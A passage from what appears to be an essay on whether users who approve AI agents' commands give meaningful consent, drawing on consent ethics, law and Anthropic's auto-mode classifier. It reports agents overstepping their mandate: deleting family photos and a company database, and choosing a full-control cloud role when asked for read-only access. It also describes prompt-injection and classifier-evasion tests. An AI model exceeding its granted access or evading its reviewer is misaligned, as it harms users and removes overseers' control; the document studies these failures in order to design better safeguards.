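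A reasonable sample would be 130 novices and 130 experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% correct predictions, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 385 independent answers per group. But each person gives 24 answers, which are correlated, so the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + (24 − 1) × r, where r is that correlation. Each group needs 72 people if r is 0.15 and 127 if r is 0.30. A pilot could estimate r. Ten points is a cautious target, since the students and professionals who read C code differed by about 31 points, but a difference of less than ten points would hardly affect who should approve an agent's actions.

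Writing predictions may make people decide more carefully. Another 65 novices and 65 experts would therefore approve or deny actions in the second part without writing predictions. Comparing them with the people who do write predictions could detect a difference of roughly seven to nine percentage points in how often people deny dangerous actions. With 390 people in the first part, the share who stop the single dangerous command would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. One session can't show how the same people would answer prompts after months of using an agent at work.

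## Is approval without understanding consent?

A study like this could show that most people approve commands they can't explain, but not whether their approvals count as consent. Philosophers have debated that question mainly in the context of medicine, where patients often sign forms they don't understand.

Suppose an agent asks Ana, "May I delete the folder drafts?", and the command behind the question is this:

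`rm -r drafts`

Ana clicks "allow" when an AI agent proposes deleting a folder, expecting to be able to recover it from the Trash. The command deletes it permanently, and she has no backup. Whether she consented to the permanent deletion depends on how much a person has to understand about an action to consent to it.

### Consent as authorisation

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises somebody to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules for consent, such as a signature on the right form.

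A person can authorise something autonomously without giving consent that is valid under the rules, and can also do the reverse. In one example, a 19-year-old decides after careful discussion to give a kidney to her twin sister. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect because her state sets the age for consenting to surgery at 21. Approval prompts tend to produce the opposite case. The only rule is that somebody must click "allow", so a user can satisfy it whatever she believes about the proposed action. If she lacks substantial understanding of that action, her click meets the rule but does not autonomously authorise the action.

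To authorise an action, a person also has to understand that they are taking on responsibility for it and handing over the authority to carry it out. Going along with a proposal is not enough. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking at school, since neither gives permission. A user who clicks "allow" to make a prompt go away may not realise that they are accepting responsibility or giving the agent authority.

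Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, take Faden and Beauchamp to hold a version of the view that people must understand every fact they would consider relevant to their decision. On this view, Ana would need to know that the deletion is permanent, if that could have changed her answer, but not how `rm` works. She wouldn't have to learn this from the prompt. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician who becomes a patient might give informed consent without hearing any explanation. Similarly, a programmer who wrote a project's Makefile could give informed consent to running `make clean` without an explanation.

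Their account also allows for broad authorisation. A patient can autonomously leave all treatment decisions to a physician, and a user who knows they can't read commands could similarly decide to trust an agent with a project. This might be genuine authorisation, provided the user understands roughly what the agent could do and what could go wrong. But the authorisation would come from that earlier decision, and the user's later approvals of individual commands would add little to it.

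### Consent as a waiver

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill start from the claims that people already have against each other, for example that nobody cuts them open or destroys their property. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* summarises their view as being that consent waives such claims in limited ways and particular contexts. Before approving the deletion, Ana would have to understand that she was giving up her claim that nobody destroy this folder.

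Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring a meeting of minds, in which the person consenting understands what the other party must disclose, including the risks and the alternatives. On that reading, Ana's waiver fails if the agent should have told her that the deletion was permanent.

*Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill, 2001) explains that people consent to an action under some description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to the action's causal consequences. A patient may agree to a genetic test without consenting to the bad news it brings, if nobody has explained what a positive result means. When the description is false, the consent may justify nothing. Nick Davidov approved deleting "temporary Microsoft Office files", so on O'Neill's view he did not consent to losing 15 years of family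 photos.

O'Neill doesn't think more information would solve the problem, because people often have more than they have time to deal with. She concludes that consent can justify much less than medical ethicists have expected it to.

### Separating disclosure from understanding

Millum and Bromwich set the lowest requirement. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), they argue that a person has to understand only three things: that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. Ana therefore needs to know that the agent is asking for permission, that clicking "allow" grants it, and that the agent will delete this folder. She doesn't need to know whether a backup exists.

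The person asking for consent may have to disclose much more than the person giving it has to understand. Millum and Bromwich defend this view in their 2021 paper with two cases. In both, a researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B, and that there may be unknown ones. In the first case, nobody has discovered risk C. In the second, the researcher knows about C and hides it. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, but the consent seems valid only in the first. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the problem in the second case is the researcher's control over the volunteer's decision, not the volunteer's ignorance.

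They therefore require the asker to disclose any fact the asker knows, has reason to think relevant, and judges the other person would reasonably expect to hear. If the agent's software can detect that Ana has no backup, the prompt should probably include that fact.

Even this minimal standard is harder to meet than it looks, because "delete" is ambiguous. In one example, Vincent agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm. He expects a thin hypodermic needle, but she uses a much wider one for taking muscle tissue, which he would have refused. Whether he consented depends on what each of them took "needle" to cover. If he took it to mean any medical needle, and she meant either that or the wide one, his consent is valid even though the wide needle surprised him. If he took it to mean a hypodermic and she meant the wide one, they failed to communicate, and he has not consented to anything.

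Ana's case works the same way. If she took "delete" to cover any kind of deletion, her consent is valid, although she didn't expect the deletion to be permanent. If she took it to mean "move to the Trash" and the request meant permanent deletion, she consented to neither action.

If the prompt had shown only `rm -r drafts`, and Ana couldn't understand it, she would have failed the third condition outright. All these accounts therefore agree that a user who approves a command with no idea what it does has not consented to that command. At most, the user has consented to the agent doing whatever it thinks best.

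Dougherty argues that the minimal standard is too low when the stakes are high. In one example, a refugee is trapped under a damaged shelter. A medic could move the refugee at a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first. The medic and the refugee share no language, so the medic can communicate only the idea of moving, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Although the medic has disclosed everything possible and the refugee knows what moving means, Dougherty holds that the consent is invalid because the refugee doesn't know about the major risk or the alternatives.

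He adds that a thumbs-down could still have counted, because refusing requires less understanding than consenting. A user who can't understand a command can therefore refuse it effectively even if they can't validly approve it.

### How well do patients understand what they sign?

Nobody has measured how many approvals of agents' actions would pass these standards, but researchers have studied medical consent for decades. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of 135 groups of participants. These are some of their results:

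| What participants had to understand or do | Share who succeeded |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The nature of the study, including that it was research | 74.7% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebos (dummy treatments) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (assigning treatments by chance) | 52.1% |

Each figure covers one component, so the share of people who understood all seven must be lower than most of the figures. If the results were unrelated, only about 4% of participants would have understood all seven. Someone who understands one component is probably more likely to understand the others, so the real share should be higher, but it can't be much above 52%.

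A few studies questioned participants months or years later, so some may have understood and then forgotten. But multiple-choice questions may have made understanding look better than it was. Participants who had to answer in their own words did worse on several components, including the study's purpose.

Nguyen and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years. They suggest this may be because understanding has reached its limit, trials have become more complex, researchers have made too little effort, or the data were too sparse to show a change. A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also found that patients' understanding was limited.

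If valid consent requires understanding all these components, a large share of trial participants never gave it. Dougherty points out that requiring full comprehension could rule out valuable treatment and research if no feasible reform would achieve that comprehension. Few people in medicine act as if they accept the strict standard. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who agreed on which facts people must understand before joining a biobank, a store of samples for research. About a third of potential participants still missed some of these facts after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel was then unwilling to exclude people who had missed them.

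Millum and Bromwich think such reactions support their lower standard, but the experts may equally have relaxed a sound standard because it had become inconvenient. Either way, it would be odd to hold Ana to a requirement that so many trial participants fail. But those participants usually have other protections, such as ethics committees and researchers with professional duties towards them, while an approval prompt may be the only check on an agent's command.

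### Is the user consenting or giving an instruction?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes medical consent as one person consenting to another doing something to them, under a certain description. Most approval prompts don't fit this structure well. When Ana drags a folder to the Trash, she is deleting it, not consenting to its deletion. When she approves an agent's command, she does much the same thing with a more complicated tool, and she isn't waiving a claim against the tool. If the result surprises her, she may have made a mistake without anyone wronging her.

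Some writers on agents therefore treat approval as delegation. *Delegation Rights* (2026) treats the user as the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, and argues that the user's authorisation should cover a specific task and be revocable. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) draws on agency law, which determines when someone acting for another has exceeded their authority. Salerno and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's limits in place when it changes its plan.

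O'Neill's argument about descriptions applies to instructions too. An employer who tells an assistant to shred a box of old newspapers hasn't told them to shred the tax records underneath.

Consent is still the right concept for some approvals. The company that runs an agent has duties to the user, so Ana waives a real claim if she lets the company copy her private files to its servers. An agent that asks to go beyond its task, as with the extras that many people approved in Yan's experiment, is also asking for something like consent, because the user's approval would extend its authority.

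### Permission, control and responsibility

Approval can make an action permissible, keep the user in control, and move responsibility to the user. The user's understanding matters in a different way for each of these.

Permission requires the least understanding when only the user's own property is at stake. Ana has the right to delete her folder for a bad reason or none, so she needs only a rough but accurate idea of what she is allowing. Her permission isn't valid if the prompt misdescribes the action or she can't tell what the action is.

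**Control** requires more, because users control an outcome only if their answer would change when the action changes in a way they care about. Someone who would approve `make clean` whether it is harmless or deletes the source code does not control the result. Users can gain control without full comprehension. *Consent and its discontents* (2025) quotes O'Neill as locating genuine consent in patients' ability to control how much information they receive and what they allow. Ana would have some control if she could ask where the folder was going or limit the agent to other folders, even if she never learned to read `rm`.

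Responsibility depends less on what the user understood than on whether the other party gave them a fair chance to understand. Dougherty adapts an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian is injured taking a shortcut through the site. Responsibility for the injury depends both on the pedestrian's choice and on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, kept the danger low and publicised it.

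If the officials did all this and the pedestrian ignored the warning sign, the pedestrian can't blame them for not knowing the risk. Similarly, a user who skips a short, clear warning that a deletion is permanent is at least partly responsible for losing the files. But if the company knows a user has no technical training and shows them only a line of shell code, that user has had no chance to learn the risk.

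A company's own evidence can weaken its claim that users consented. Millum and Bromwich warn that researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep communicating in ways they know people don't understand when better ways are available. Most of Anthropic's professional testers approved a dangerous command. Whatever the reason, a company with such results has less excuse for treating every click as an informed decision.

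Valid permission doesn't end the duties of an agent's maker. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient called Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. He may grasp enough to give valid consent, but they think it could still be wrong to enrol him, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well. They think this duty grows with the stakes, so researchers should sometimes test a patient's understanding first. By the same reasoning, an agent's maker would owe users more help in deciding whether to delete a company's database than in deciding whether to delete a thumbnail.

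### What the law requires

The law often requires less than Faden and Beauchamp do. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Recital 42, part of the law's introduction, an informed person should know at least who is responsible for processing their data and for what purposes. People can know both without being able to predict what will happen to the data. The GDPR also lets them withdraw consent at any time, though this doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

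Contract law can bind people to terms they didn't understand. In *L'Estrange v Graucob*, a 1934 English case, a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded the seller's liability for defects. The machine didn't work properly, but the court held her to the form. Lord Justice Scrutton ruled that a signature binds the signer whether or not they have read the document, unless there was fraud or misrepresentation. Later consumer laws have limited the unfair terms that a business can enforce.

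The rule protects sellers who rely on a signature. This reason could apply when an agent buys something with the user's approval, since the seller needs to know that the sale will stand. It hardly applies to Ana's folder, because no one else relied on her click. The exception for misrepresentation fits Davidov's case better than the rule does, if he remembers the prompt correctly.

### When the action affects other people

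Ana can accept a risk to her own folder, but she can't accept one on her colleagues' behalf. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders who have never dealt with it. Understanding an action doesn't give a user the authority to approve it. A developer who knows exactly what `git push origin --delete old-login` does still needs the team's authority to delete a shared branch. Under the GDPR, a shop owner can't consent on behalf of customers whose addresses an agent proposes to send elsewhere, although the law may allow the transfer on other grounds.

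Ignorance is also a weaker excuse when other people suffer the consequences. Someone who approves an unreadable command on their own computer may be taking a foolish risk with their own files, but on a shared server they take that risk for colleagues who haven't agreed to it. Those colleagues could reasonably blame the user for approving without understanding. The company that wrote the prompt may share the blame if it gave the user no way to find out what the command would do.

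The people affected by an agent's action usually aren't asked to approve it. The customers of PocketOS, whose bookings disappeared with its database, had no chance to refuse the deletion. If there had been an approval prompt, they would have depended on the person answering it to understand the request.

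## What can replace or support approval by users who cannot judge the action?

When the person answering a prompt can't understand the request, everyone who depends on the answer needs some other protection. Designers have five main options, and each asks something different of the user:

| Option | What the user has to do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | Say clearly what they want, and answer an occasional question | It may take a vague request for permission, or miss effects hidden in files |
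| Limits on what the agent can reach | Choose which folders, accounts and websites to open to it | The agent can still do harm inside the limits |
| Staged changes | Look at the result, then keep or discard it | Nobody can discard a message that has already gone out |
| Approval of plans | Read a plan in ordinary language and compare it with their goal | The agent's later steps may not match the plan |
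| Referral to an expert | Recognise that they need help, and have someone to ask | The expert may be unavailable or inattentive |

Setting limits mostly requires knowledge that ordinary users have. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, found that Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. This protects users even if they don't know what a virtual machine is. They still have to choose which folders to share, but they can identify the ones that hold their tax records better than any software can.

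Limiting an agent's access doesn't protect the files it can still reach. The family photos that Cowork deleted were apparently on the desktop that Nick Davidov had asked it to organise. Limits also don't necessarily end approval requests. thezvi's *Claude Coworks* reports that Claire Vo, an early tester, complained that Cowork too often asked for approval to open files and displayed technical details that could confuse people.

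An agent can stage its changes before they take effect, so that the user judges a result instead of a command. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries. Engineers receive the finished work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they are added to the shared version. Reviewing the code takes an engineer, but someone who can't program could notice a wrong price on the finished page. Systems such as Caper can stage file changes similarly, and an agent can leave an email as a draft.

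Plans are also easier to read than commands, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often. But a plan to "delete the old branches" is as ambiguous as the request to clean them up. A plan also limits the agent only if something checks the agent's later commands against it.

An expert can also make decisions in advance rather than one prompt at a time, so the user doesn't have to recognise a dangerous command. A company's administrators can decide which actions Claude Code's automated reviewer must never allow, even when an employee asks for them. SecurityBrief US describes a Microsoft tool, Agent Control Specification, that is meant to let developers place controls at key points in an agent's work. People who use an agent at home usually have no expert to set these limits.

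### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the automated reviewer in Claude Code. Anthropic described in March how it handles an action:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also follows the user's own narrow rules, but sets aside broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control.
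3. It passes everything else to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs.
5. If it wants to block the action, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step before making a final decision.
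6. After a final block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The second step suits programmers better than other people. Someone who doesn't use version control may have no way to recover a document the agent has overwritten.

The classifier applies more than 20 default rules to block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or on passwords the agent happened to find, or interfere with shared systems. By default, it trusts only the project the user is working on.

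The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Leaving out the output protects the classifier from malicious instructions in web pages and files. A separate check looks for those instructions. But the classifier also loses context. If Claude asks to cancel job abc123, and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the name in a list or made it up.

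Anthropic has since given the classifier some information about the current state. Before a command that could discard work, its input now shows which changes Git hasn't stored, and before a push it shows whether the destination is public or private.

The classifier can catch risks that an attentive user without technical knowledge might miss. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full control of the account. Auto mode's classifier blocked it. A user who didn't know the cloud service would have seen only an unfamiliar role name.

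### How often auto mode is wrong

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier's quick first answer and for the full process:

| Test | Error | First answer only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the attempt | 1.8% | 5.7% |

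The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. It detected something that looked like approval without checking whether that approval covered the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't asked Claude to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it has found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefits.

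In a later test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks designed to defeat the classifier into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode did far worse in the paired tasks of Wu, Chen and colleagues, where it blocked only 3.9% of the harmful commands.

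OpenAI tested Auto-review, the automated reviewer in its Codex, and found a catch rate close to the one auto mode had on the commands shown to professional testers. The two tests had little in common, though.

Anthropic commissioned a more direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read and ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so most of the gap comes from the models and is weak evidence about which reviewer is better. Auto-review made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex ran in its Full Access mode. The test used versions from July, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time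 Anthropic published the results.

### From option to default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview that users had to switch on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to keep using the mode in isolated environments, and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intention was ambiguous or when it had too little information about the surrounding systems.

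On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. Large organisations still had to switch it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

The October change matters most for people without technical training, because it extends auto mode beyond programming. Anthropic's published figures all come from Claude Code, so they don't show how often auto mode would stop, for example, an email that reveals a colleague's salary.

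### How much harm gets through?

A simple calculation shows what the catch rates mean in practice:

uncaught harms = requests × share that are dangerous × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose that 1,000 requests reach the reviewer and ten of them are dangerous. Assume that every dangerous request does equal harm if it runs, and that each reviewer performs as well as in the tests. The expert's catch rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured it.

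| Reviewer | Catch rate | Uncaught harms per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.0 |
| Professional testers | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Auto mode, on the same commands | 89.0% | 1.1 |
| Auto mode, on real actions that went too far | 83% | 1.7 |
| Auto mode, on harm hidden behind the command | 3.9% | 9.6 |
| A careful expert (assumed) | 95% | 0.5 |

If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large, but the ratios between them would stay the same. The kind of danger matters more than the choice of reviewer. Auto mode barely helps against hidden effects, and a trial run such as Caper's would help more than a reviewer that is better at reading commands.

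An agent that doesn't wait for approval can also do more work, and so make more mistakes. It would have to make about eight times as many requests for auto mode to let through as much total harm as the testers did. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests. Pull requests aren't tool calls, but this suggests an increase well short of eightfold.

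Auto mode's blocks are more often false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. With ten dangerous requests in 1,000, it would block about eight of them and four harmless ones, so about two thirds of its blocks would be right. With one dangerous request in 1,000, only about one block in six would be right. Users would then usually be correct to overrule a block, and could easily get into the habit of doing so.

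### Should untrained users have to watch for danger?

Anthropic advises Cowork users to limit the agent's access by keeping financial documents and other sensitive files away from it and extending its internet access only to sites they trust. Anthropic also gives them the different job of monitoring Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads.

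Most people can do the first job. Willison does "not think it is fair" to expect the second of people who aren't programmers. He credits Anthropic for admitting that its filters can't guarantee protection against future attacks. But if those filters can miss an attack, a user who has never heard of prompt injection will probably miss it too.

The advice may be unfair but still have some use. Some people who supervised agents on manipulative websites avoided trouble by stopping the agent as soon as something surprised them, which took no technical knowledge. An untrained user might notice an agent opening a bank's website during a task about holiday photos, but would be much less likely to notice a command that sends the photos to the wrong address. It makes sense to give such users a stop button and encourage them to use it, but not to rely on them as a defence.

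### Rules that keep a person in charge

Others hold that people must keep control, whatever software can do. Microsoft takes this position in a draft code of conduct for its AI models, published on 14 September 2026. The code's overriding aim is that humans keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft to train its models, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

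Many of the draft's requirements don't assume that the user understands the agent's actions. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) lists several: a model must never resist interruption or shutdown, must work with as few privileges as possible, and must stop at an agreed point until somebody authorises it to continue. It must also fail at a task rather than seriously violate the code. A user can press "stop" or benefit from narrow privileges without being able to read program code.

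Other requirements help only people who understand what they see. The model has to show operations with lasting effects before it runs them. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) says the model must also make its reasoning visible, and *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says it must communicate in ways that humans can understand. But an understandable message can still omit an important consequence, such as the deletion of the backups.

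The user may not be the person in control. Hennis explains that the code comes first, then the deploying organisation's policies, then the user's preferences. The draft covers only Microsoft's own models, so it wouldn't bind another company's model running in a Microsoft product.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Elsewhere, the Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which in effect means referring the decision to an expert.

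Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve each action. It comes closest with systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two competent people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The article applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it wouldn't cover most everyday actions an agent takes for an ordinary user. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the Act places no duty of competent oversight on someone who has an agent tidy the files on their own computer.

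*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle the requirement for effective human oversight. A company can show that its product has an approval button far more easily than it can show that the people pressing it understand the system.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Although the company found that professionals stopped few dangerous commands, this advice covers a few important actions rather than hundreds of routine ones, so someone who knows the system can look into each of them. The advice assumes expertise, however. A small shop owner who cannot read the commands would gain very little from reviewing them, and would do better to ask whoever set up the database.

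### What only the user knows

A sound approval depends on what an action changes, how far its effects reach, whether anyone can undo it and whether it fits what the user wanted. Software can in principle establish most of the first three, for example by reading a Makefile, counting the rows a query would delete or checking for a backup. The fourth is harder to establish because it may depend partly on things only the user knows.

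Suppose Ana has spent the morning editing notes.txt and then tells the agent to "go back to the clean version". The agent proposes this:

`git restore notes.txt`

An automated reviewer can find out that the file contains changes Git hasn't stored, but not whether Ana wants to discard her morning's work or has forgotten that this file is part of the project. More computing power or a better model might produce a better guess, but Ana can answer immediately if someone asks her in terms she understands: "This will permanently discard the changes you made to notes.txt this morning. Is that what you want?"

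Other questions of this kind include how much the user is willing to spend, who may learn about their health, and whether a blurry photo is the only one they have of a grandparent. A reviewer can learn some of these preferences from the user's earlier choices, but the user may never have faced this choice before or may have changed their mind. The user also can't answer for other people, such as a colleague who may still need a shared branch.

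Users can answer such questions only if the description is true, so it should come from a record of what the action would do, not from what the agent says it intends. If Davidov's prompt had shown him a folder of family photos, he could have refused without knowing anything about the command.
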